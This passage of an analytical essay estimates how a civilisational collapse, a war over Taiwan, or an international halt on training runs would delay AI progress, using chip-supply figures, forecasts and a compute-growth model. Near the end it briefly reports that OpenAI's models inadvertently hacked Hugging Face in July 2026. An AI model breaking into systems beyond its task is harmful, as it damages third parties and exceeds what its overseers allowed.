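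Older chips would return much sooner than advanced ones. The first commercial microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its makers used far simpler equipment than chipmakers use today. Survivors could also salvage working computers, perhaps for decades. A collapse could therefore delay the most advanced AI hardware much longer than it delayed computing in general.

Geography would make the problem worse in a nuclear war, because most of the firms in the table are in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. Losing only Taiwan's factories would be less severe, since most of the suppliers would still exist.

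### Decades, centuries or never

A delay of decades is plausible if several industrial countries survive with their universities, power grids and ports. Germany and Japan rebuilt quickly after 1945, and bombed German university departments had caught up by 1961. These recoveries are better evidence than the estimates above because they actually happened, but both countries had outside help and could buy machines from places that had not been bombed. After a global war, rebuilders might have neither. The evidence for a delay of only decades is therefore fairly good for ordinary industry and much weaker for advanced chips.

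A delay of centuries becomes more likely if most people die or industry stops everywhere. Regrowing the population alone could take that long. At 1.5% a year, 800 million people would need about 150 years to become 8 billion again, and 8 million people would need about 460. Both figures are illustrative, and a smaller population could make up some of the difference by putting a larger share of its people into research. The only other evidence is one industrial revolution and a set of guessed multipliers, which is too little to tell whether the delay would be 200 years or 2,000.

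The evidence on permanent failure to recover is the weakest of all. No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is no record of how often one recovers. Past societies did lose skills for centuries, but people elsewhere eventually brought those skills back or invented them again, which can't be counted on when everybody is starting over. The main things that could prevent recovery are a climate that no longer suits farming and repeated collapses that use up what each recovery needs. Rodriguez thinks natural resources would probably be enough for one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure about many. MacAskill's estimate of a 5% to 10% chance of failure is reasonable if a forecast needs a number, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1% or 20%.

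## A war over Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

A war over Taiwan could stop production of nearly all AI chips, though it would destroy far less than a collapse of all advanced industry. China regards the self-governed island as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and most of the firms that supply chip factories are outside Taiwan. The delay to AI would depend on how much production survived, how long the rest took to replace, and how closely AI progress follows the supply of computing power.

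### Factories in Taiwan and Arizona

Nvidia and other American firms design the most powerful AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), Taiwan was producing virtually all the advanced chips that train and run the leading AI models in August 2025. They knew of no company other than TSMC making such chips at the scale and precision the best models need.

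TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first factory was increasing its output and contributing to profits. The chip designer AMD (2026) announced the start of work on a fifth factory on 4 December, and plans to have its next server processors made in Arizona. The whole American expansion will cost $265 billion, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

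| Arizona factory | Progress |
|---|---|
| First | making chips since early 2025 |
| Second | equipment due in late 2026, first output in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | construction began in December 2026 |

Arizona probably still makes only a small share of the world's AI chips, because just one factory there is in production. A finished chip also needs packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory and outside connections. In 2025, TSMC still had to send its Arizona chips to Taiwan for this. It plans packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

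The damage from a war therefore depends on when it starts. In 2027, TSMC would have one Arizona factory running and perhaps a second starting up. By 2031 it might have four or five, with their own chip packaging.

### The odds of an invasion or blockade

Forecasters disagree about the chance of a conflict. By November 2025, 886 people had answered casens's question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* had 56 forecasters in December 2024 and 90 a year later. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* shows the price on Polymarket, a real-money betting site. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold, which uses play money.

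| Event | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% |
| | Polymarket, July 2026 | 13% |
| | Manifold | 22% |
| Invasion by the end of 2029 | Manifold | 37% |
| Blockade by the end of 2029 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 40% (30% a year earlier) |
| Blockade by the end of 2034 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 70% (50% a year earlier) |

The figures are easier to compare as hazard rates, meaning the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Metaculus's invasion forecast implies about 5% a year and Polymarket's about 9%. Manifold's two figures imply about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029, though the essay's author thought Manifold's 22% for 2027 was a bit high and had bet against it. The newer blockade forecasts imply 12% or 13% a year throughout.

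RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) reports a much lower estimate from another crowd of forecasters, who gave a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the six months from late November 2025. That is about 2% a year. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in risk, which could be lower in those six months than in 2029.

American officials expect that pattern. In October 2026, several told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). China's leader, Xi Jinping, has told his forces to be ready by 2027, but purges have left only two active members on a military commission that once had seven. The officials also think China wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election, and that the risk will rise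 if the current ruling party wins again. They spoke anonymously and could be wrong about China's intentions, but their view is newer than any forecast in the table and suggests the table's odds for 2027 are too high.

The risk of war also depends on progress in AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they would have a reason to cut off its chips before the Arizona factories made this pointless. They still expect politics to matter more to China than chips. Even so, forecasts of very fast American progress should not assume that the risk of war stays the same.

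### Installed chips and new ones

A blockade or invasion would stop new chips from leaving Taiwan. AI companies could still use the chips they already have to train models, run experiments and serve users. If they used a constant amount of computing power, losing the supply of new chips for a few years would do little harm.

But AI companies have relied on rapid growth in computing power. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at that rate for long enough, chips less than a year old provide three fifths of the total computing power.

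Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year when a war shuts Taiwan's factories. Factories elsewhere keep producing chips at a constant tenth of the previous world rate. Three years later the stock is only 27% larger, when it would otherwise have grown nearly sixteenfold. It would normally have grown by 27% in about three months, so it is about two years and nine months behind. If half of world production had survived, the stock would have more than doubled in the three years, but it would still be about two years behind. Even a partial loss of production therefore sets the stock back by most of the time the loss lasts, because the remaining production stays constant when it would otherwise have grown.

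If a war cut the supply of new chips, AI companies could partly make up for it by using more of the chips they already have for training. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the leading companies could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two this way, even if their total stock of chips grew more slowly. In a war, this would work only until they ran out of chips to move, and it would leave fewer for customers or experiments.

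A war would hurt some countries more than others. The United States depends heavily on Taiwan, but China also relies on it for much of its computing power, and Chinese factories are not yet very competitive. The essay on Taiwan suggests that the United States might therefore keep much of its lead, since it would also stop selling chips to China. The essay also considers a case in which Taiwan's factories survive as leverage in negotiations and China gains better access to them in a settlement. Either outcome matters for forecasting which country reaches a milestone first, but a war would affect when anyone reaches it mainly by reducing the world's supply of new chips.

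### Estimates of the setback

The essay on Taiwan cites two estimates of how long chip production would take to recover. One, from a report, is that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from a discussion the essay calls "more apocalyptic", is that microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The essay doesn't give the reasoning behind either figure.

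The two estimates measure different things. A rival could learn to make chips as good as TSMC's within 20 months and still lack the factories to make enough of them. The 15-year figure is about the total number of processors the world could produce. Epoch AI's estimates of how long chip projects take in peacetime fall between the two:

| What has to happen | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Other firms catch up with TSMC's technology | 20 months |
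| A company greatly expands an existing factory | about 2 years |
| A company builds a new leading-edge factory | 4 to 5 years |
| World processor output recovers from early-2000s levels | perhaps 15 years |

Expanding a factory takes two years, largely because its equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Most of that equipment comes from the Dutch firm ASML, and after a war every chipmaker would order it at once.

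TSMC's Arizona project is the best real example of replacing Taiwan's production, and its timeline fits the estimate for a new factory. TSMC took nearly five years from announcing the project to making its first chips there, even though its engineers in Taiwan were free to help and its suppliers were working normally. The second factory should produce its first chips less than a year after its equipment arrives. Half-finished factories could therefore be the quickest way to restore production, if their equipment had already shipped when the war began.

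If the fighting stayed close to Taiwan, sharply reduced supply seems more likely to last two to five years than twenty months or fifteen years. Twenty months is too short to replace TSMC's volume. Fifteen years would be plausible if the war also destroyed factories in South Korea or the United States, or stopped Japanese and Dutch firms from supplying equipment and materials. The loss of Taiwan alone seems unlikely to keep production so low for so long, because most of the supply chain would survive.

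A blockade might do much less damage. If it ended after six months with the factories intact, the world would lose six months of Taiwanese output and perhaps some time restarting production, which would be close to a pause. An invasion that destroyed the factories would cause a lasting loss, especially if TSMC's engineers died or refused to work for China. According to the essay on Taiwan, much of TSMC's lead reportedly rests on its engineers and on knowledge that only a few people hold. This makes Germany after 1933, where departments recovered from losing buildings but not from losing scientists, more relevant than the number of destroyed factories.

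### Military spending on AI

A war could also speed AI up. The American government's wartime research office advanced radar and electronics in the 1940s, and a government at war over Taiwan might try to do the same for AI. The essay on Taiwan raises the possibility that American or Chinese leaders would begin to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously during the conflict. AGI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. The essay describes possible secret crash programmes, but also possible attacks on chip factories and data centres that could delay AGI significantly.

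Money would speed up the construction of data centres more than the supply of chips to put in them. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects usually take one or two years, and Epoch AI thinks heavy government spending could shorten other projects too. The wartime office of the 1940s paid universities and firms that could hire people and buy what they needed, but a government that had just lost access to Taiwan could pay any price for advanced chips and still get few of them for several years.

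The project could, however, take over the chips already in the country. Suppose, as an invented example, that the leading AI company had a fifth of its country's AI computing power and the government gave it the rest. Its computing power would immediately rise fivefold, equal to about 21 months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. The project could therefore reach a near-term milestone sooner, even if the world's stock of chips did not grow.

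The gain would come only once, and other companies and researchers would lose what the project gained. Secrecy would also stop researchers from learning from one another's results, as the breakdown of scientific exchange did after 1914. Military AI might not need the same advances as AGI. A short war with a large government project could plausibly speed up AI within that project, but if a war cut chip supply for five years, the shortage would probably outweigh the extra money.

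### From computing power to time horizon

To turn a shortage of chips into a delay, a forecaster needs to know how AI progress depends on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues, whose model of slower compute growth gave an earlier example of widening delays, derive a simple answer from the ideas equation. In their model, an AI's time horizon $Y$ depends on the computing power $C$ that its developer uses to train it and on the quality $A$ of its algorithms:

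$$Y = F(AC)$$

Doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$, because better algorithms get more out of each calculation. The product $AC$ is called effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not assume a particular form for the function $F$.

Write $g$ with a subscript for the yearly growth rate of each quantity, measured in logarithms. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

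$$g_Y = s\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $s$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The next step is to find out how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues use the ideas equation, with the computing power for experiments, $E$, as the only research input. Dividing both sides of that equation by $A$ gives

$$g_A \propto \frac{E^{\,l}}{A^{\,b}}$$

If $E$ grows steadily, $g_A$ settles at a constant rate, which is possible only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at $l\,g_E$ and the bottom at $b\,g_A$, so

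$$g_A = \frac{l}{b}\,g_E$$

If developers also divide their computing power between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate $g$ as the total. Putting this into the equation for the time horizon gives

$$g_Y = s\left(1 + \frac{l}{b}\right) g$$

From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's computing power for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both growth rates were constant, $s$ must have been constant too. If $s$ stays constant, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

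Whitfill and colleagues estimate $s$ at about 0.45 and take $l/b$ to be 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI. With these values, doubling a developer's computing power eventually makes the time horizon about 85% longer. The larger training run alone would make it 37% longer, and better algorithms from the extra experiments account for the rest.

The claim that computing power caused the growth depends on the model's assumptions, because the historical trends can't show it. Any other input that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would fit the trends equally well. Sudden rises and falls in wartime production helped economists with a similar problem, but AI computing power has not yet fallen suddenly.

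### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues could test one part of the model, the claim that $s$ is constant. If it is, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among AI models with the same algorithms. They used two families with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes that its developer trained in nearly the same way, so training compute varies while the algorithms stay almost fixed.

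They inferred most of the time horizons from the models' scores on standard benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 91% of the remaining variation. The slope was similar in both families, as the model predicts.

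The line bent slightly at the top, where extra computing power lengthened the time horizon by less, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so training was more efficient at some sizes than others. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the straight line explained 95% of the variation. A curve that flattened at the top still fitted slightly better, explaining 97%.

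They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems right. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute but come from only two model families. The test also deliberately compares models with the same algorithms, so it doesn't measure the effect of experiments on algorithms. That effect is the other half of the theory and accounts for nearly half of the predicted growth.

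### Why harder milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs up to 2030, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. No war is involved. They compare the results with a world in which compute keeps growing as it did from 2018 to 2025:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
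| Month-long tasks at 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Growth slows only from about 2028, so a milestone slips further the more of the distance to it remains by then. Suppose that growth falls to a fraction $f$ of its old rate in year $S$, and that a milestone was due in a later year $T$. The remaining $T - S$ years of progress now take $(T-S)/f$ years, so

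$$\text{delay} = (T - S)\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

For example, if growth falls to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives two years late, and one due in 2031 arrives six years late. An AI reaches 50% success on tasks of a given length before it reaches 80%, so the 80% milestone has a later $T$ and is delayed longer.

The delays are much longer if the relationship between computing power and time horizon flattens, as the Llama and Qwen data tentatively suggest. AI then reaches 50% success on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two, because each increase in time horizon takes more computing power than the last, and more of that power has to come after the slowdown. The main estimates of the delay are therefore too low if returns to computing power are falling, and too high if they are rising.

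### The cost of a temporary chip shortage

The same rule gives a quick estimate of the delay from a temporary shortage. Suppose a conflict halves compute growth for three years, and growth then returns to its old rate. Time-horizon growth also halves, so AI makes a year and a half of normal progress in those three years, and every later milestone comes a year and a half late.

If a war halved the growth rate of computing power, rather than the number of chips, a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen. The time horizon would double between two and three times in the three years instead of about five times. In general, the delay is the length of the shortage multiplied by the fraction of growth lost. A conflict that removed 80% of compute growth for four years would delay progress by a little over three years.

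The rule is less reliable if computing power suddenly stops growing altogether. It implies that AI progress would stop too, but researchers could still use their existing chips to go on finding better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust to a new growth rate, which is reasonable when computing power is growing quickly but much less so when it isn't growing.

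The ideas equation gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that computing power had been growing 3.3-fold a year and then stayed level for three years. With the values above and $l$ at 0.6, algorithms would still become about six times as efficient in those years, compared with thirtyfold on the old trend. The time horizon would end the three years about 2.2 years behind, not three. The lag would then grow towards three years after chip production recovered, because the progress from a few years of experiments on old chips would matter less and less as the number of new chips grew. A forecaster interested in a milestone just after a war should therefore expect a shorter delay than one interested in a milestone ten years later. (These figures are illustrative, and the value of $l$ is especially uncertain.)

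### Research labour

In the model, computing power is the only limit on progress in algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if such a process began. Losing Taiwan's chips might then delay AI very little.

Including human researchers in the model shortens the estimated delay only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithms depend on both computing power and labour, with about two thirds of the weight on labour, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so three years of halved growth would delay progress by about 16 months instead of 18. The difference is small because staff grows much more slowly than computing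 power, and because training a larger model still requires more chips however many people work on it.

AI researchers could matter far more, since their number can grow much faster than a company's staff. If compute growth halved from 3.3-fold a year, research labour would have to grow roughly 5.5-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to make up for it fully, using the appendix's values. No company could hire people that quickly, but AI labour might grow at that pace if AI could do most research tasks. However, AI researchers run on the same chips that a war would make scarce. More efficient algorithms would let each chip do more research, but developers would also have to divide their chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

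### The projection and the data from 2026

Time horizons in 2026 fit the old trend reasonably well. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the 50% time horizon is about eight hours at the end of 2026 and keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2029. That matches the date on the old trend. (The eight hours is a rough figure for this calculation, and METR did not measure it.)

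This agreement does not count against the projected slowdown, because OpenAI's projection stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and so predicts similar time horizons for 2026. The first useful test will be whether growth in OpenAI's computing power slows as projected.

Epoch AI's chip figures are harder to reconcile with the model. Growth fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the logarithmic growth rate has halved. If the model applied directly to world chip sales, time horizons should have grown about half as fast since then, but they have not.

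The likely reason is that world sales are a poor measure of how much computing power one leading company uses for research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and each dollar also buys more computing power every year. A company can keep its research compute growing faster than world sales by taking a larger share of the chips, though not indefinitely. Forecasts of a war's effect should therefore track the chips that reach the leading AI companies as well as the total that factories sell.

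Growth in computing power may also slow without a war. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because companies have to move from renting chips to building data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. If the 2025 trend continued, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess was about 2035. If a war came during this slowdown, a complete halt of two years would still delay growth by about two years, but any chips destroyed in the fighting would take longer to replace than if growth had not slowed.

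## Proposals to halt AI research

Governments could also delay AI on purpose by forbidding people to train more capable systems. Such a halt would not make chips scarce, as a war over Taiwan would. It would make some research illegal, as the Soviet ban on genetics did, but its supporters want to prevent a catastrophe rather than protect a doctrine. They also want every country to take part, so that no foreign laboratory continues the work.

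### The draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California have since written a full agreement with commentary on each article, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

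The limits on compute depend on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | no approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Above $10^{24}$ | banned |

The cap is low enough to ban training runs of a size that companies had already carried out. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train its V3 model. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned level. Owners could keep running existing models.

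Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Developers could continue to work on narrower systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

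A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. The United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, so either could veto one on its own soil. Each would still use its intelligence services to watch the other. Penalties would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres, even in countries that never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only by giving up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

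### Supporters and opponents

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop well before a dangerous model exists, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft agreement, writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett adds that once a dangerous model exists, a country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

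People disagree about how much risk justifies a halt. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10%.

If the danger is small, a halt would do a lot of harm. Patients would wait decades for treatments that better AI might have found sooner, and many would die before getting them. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would forgo benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

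Other critics think a short pause would be enough, because more capable AI could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to do this research or too untrustworthy to be given it. Much of the disagreement depends on whether safety researchers can make progress without more capable models, because if they can't, a long halt mostly postpones the danger.

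A halt would also give governments new powers over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, a few people at a private company could control superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, people would live under surveillance for decades without avoiding much harm. Threatening air strikes is also dangerous, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

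### Why a cap on compute wears out

A cap limits the operations that developers can use, but better algorithms let them achieve more with the same number. Suppose a dangerous system needs $G$ times the capped compute with today's algorithms, and algorithms become $a$ times as efficient every year. Developers could train the system within the cap after

$$T = \frac{\ln G}{\ln a}$$

years. If the system needs 10,000 times the cap and algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap buys about 8.4 years. If restrictions on research also cut algorithmic progress to a quarter of that rate on a log scale, or about 1.32-fold a year, it buys about 34.

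| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 1.32-fold | 34 years |
| Twofold | 13 years |
| Threefold | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 5.1 years |
| Tenfold | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2 years |

Researchers have not settled which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds a median of about tenfold, but warns that this method is quite unreliable. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

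The delay caused by the halt is shorter than these times, because developers would have needed some time to build the system anyway. Suppose the largest training runs already use 1% of the compute the system needs. According to the same safety report, training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued and algorithms improved threefold a year, developers would close the 100-fold gap in about 1.7 years without a cap. The halt would then delay the system by 6.7 years, from 1.7 to 8.4.

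The draft agreement lets authorities lower the cap as algorithms improve, but they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as compute.

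A compute cap would slow algorithmic research somewhat, because researchers need chips for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine with eight older chips. However, Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale.

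*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think a cap would last longer. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Most of the rest came from changes that help larger models more, above all the transformer. At the small-model rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take at least 22 years to close. But they extrapolated from very small models, and a cap of $10^{24}$ is high enough for developers to get much of the benefit of scale.

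The two studies are compatible because an innovation can take little computing power to discover and still be much more useful to somebody with a large data centre. A cap would therefore leave many discoveries possible but reduce what developers gained from them.

The threefold rate also comes from years in which research input was growing quickly. As an illustration, if input stayed level, the ideas equation, with the uncertain values used for the chip shortage, would give about a 21-fold improvement in 8.4 years, not 10,000-fold. So a halt that limited the number of researchers and their experiments could last much longer than the simple formula implies.

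Cutting algorithmic progress to a quarter of its old rate would be hard, though. If $l$ is set to 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, authorities would have to stop about 90% of the research.

### What could shorten the delay

Secret work is the most direct threat. Suppose a government hides 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at the 2025 price. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, these chips could perform $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations in a year, or 50 times the cap. Algorithms would then have to improve only 200-fold to close the remaining gap, which would take less than five years at threefold a year. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

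A government that expected a halt might also stockpile chips beforehand. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI could do the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up work on superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, so that part of their case is weaker.

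If only some countries stopped, the delay would be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Countries that joined an agreement could also break it later. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country that broke an AI agreement could move faster than North Korea did, because it would already have the chips.

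Developers might also catch up quickly when the halt ended. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If that continued through a ten-year halt, the same budget would buy almost 14 times as much computing power at the end. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so developers would recover about 1.6 of the ten years at once. The ban on research into better chips is partly meant to prevent such gains. Extra chips could not make up for all the lost time, because some experiments must wait for others.

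### Human cloning and germline editing

Supporters of restraint can point to human cloning. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries banned the cloning of people, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. The bans may not be the only reason, because cloning primates was also difficult. Chinese scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method until 2018.

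Restraint in editing the human germline (making genetic changes that later generations can inherit) has failed at least once. Many countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and most scientists in the field opposed trying it. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

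He Jiankui could work in secret because he needed only a small team and the ordinary equipment of genetics and fertility laboratories. Training a leading AI model is much harder to hide. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $300 million, and they need a large building and a lot of electricity. Some research on algorithms is easier to hide, because a few people with modest equipment can do it. Unlike a child cloned in secret, a finished AI model can also be copied a million times at almost no cost.

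The biggest difference between AI and human cloning or germline editing is the reward. Few people want to clone themselves, and doctors can prevent or treat many inherited diseases without changing the germline. AI companies expect enormous profits, and governments want military and economic advantages. The record on cloning shows that restraint can last for decades when demand is weak, but it is little evidence of whether restraint would last for a technology in such high demand.

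Genetic engineering had more commercial promise. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, but let most of the field continue. A ban on advancing general-purpose AI, however, would stop the work that the leading companies value most.

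### The request to pause cryptography research

A much narrower request for restraint became public in December 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. It wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarising the New York Times story).

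In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported a request from the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, two companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Both companies were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The weaknesses do not affect the government's newer encryption standards,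 which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, opposes slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports care over what researchers disclose and when. But she argues that people trust a code because experts have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate researchers would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

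Her argument is strong for cryptography because defenders can respond to what researchers find by replacing weak codes, and the new standards already exist. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody has a comparable remedy for superintelligence, so discovering how to build it would not help defenders in the same way. Her point about adversaries does apply to a halt by one country, which is why MIRI's researchers want a global one.

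A pause in cryptography alone would barely delay AI in general. More important for forecasters, VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is true, figures for chips, staff and spending would not show some delays, and outsiders could mistake an official delay for a technical problem.

### Political support

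No government has adopted MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was yet worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggested starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

Proposals for a halt have some support outside government. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatures don't show what share of voters agree, because people chose whether to sign.

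Accidents may increase support for a halt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that this and other breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI, though curbs can be much weaker than a halt.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised the possibility of an AI slowdown, according to the gentic news article *Anthropic, OpenAI Float Global AI Slowdown in Strategy Posts*. They said it would need global coordination but did not propose a treaty or a way to verify one.

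## Forecasts that set catastrophe aside, and one that multiplies it in

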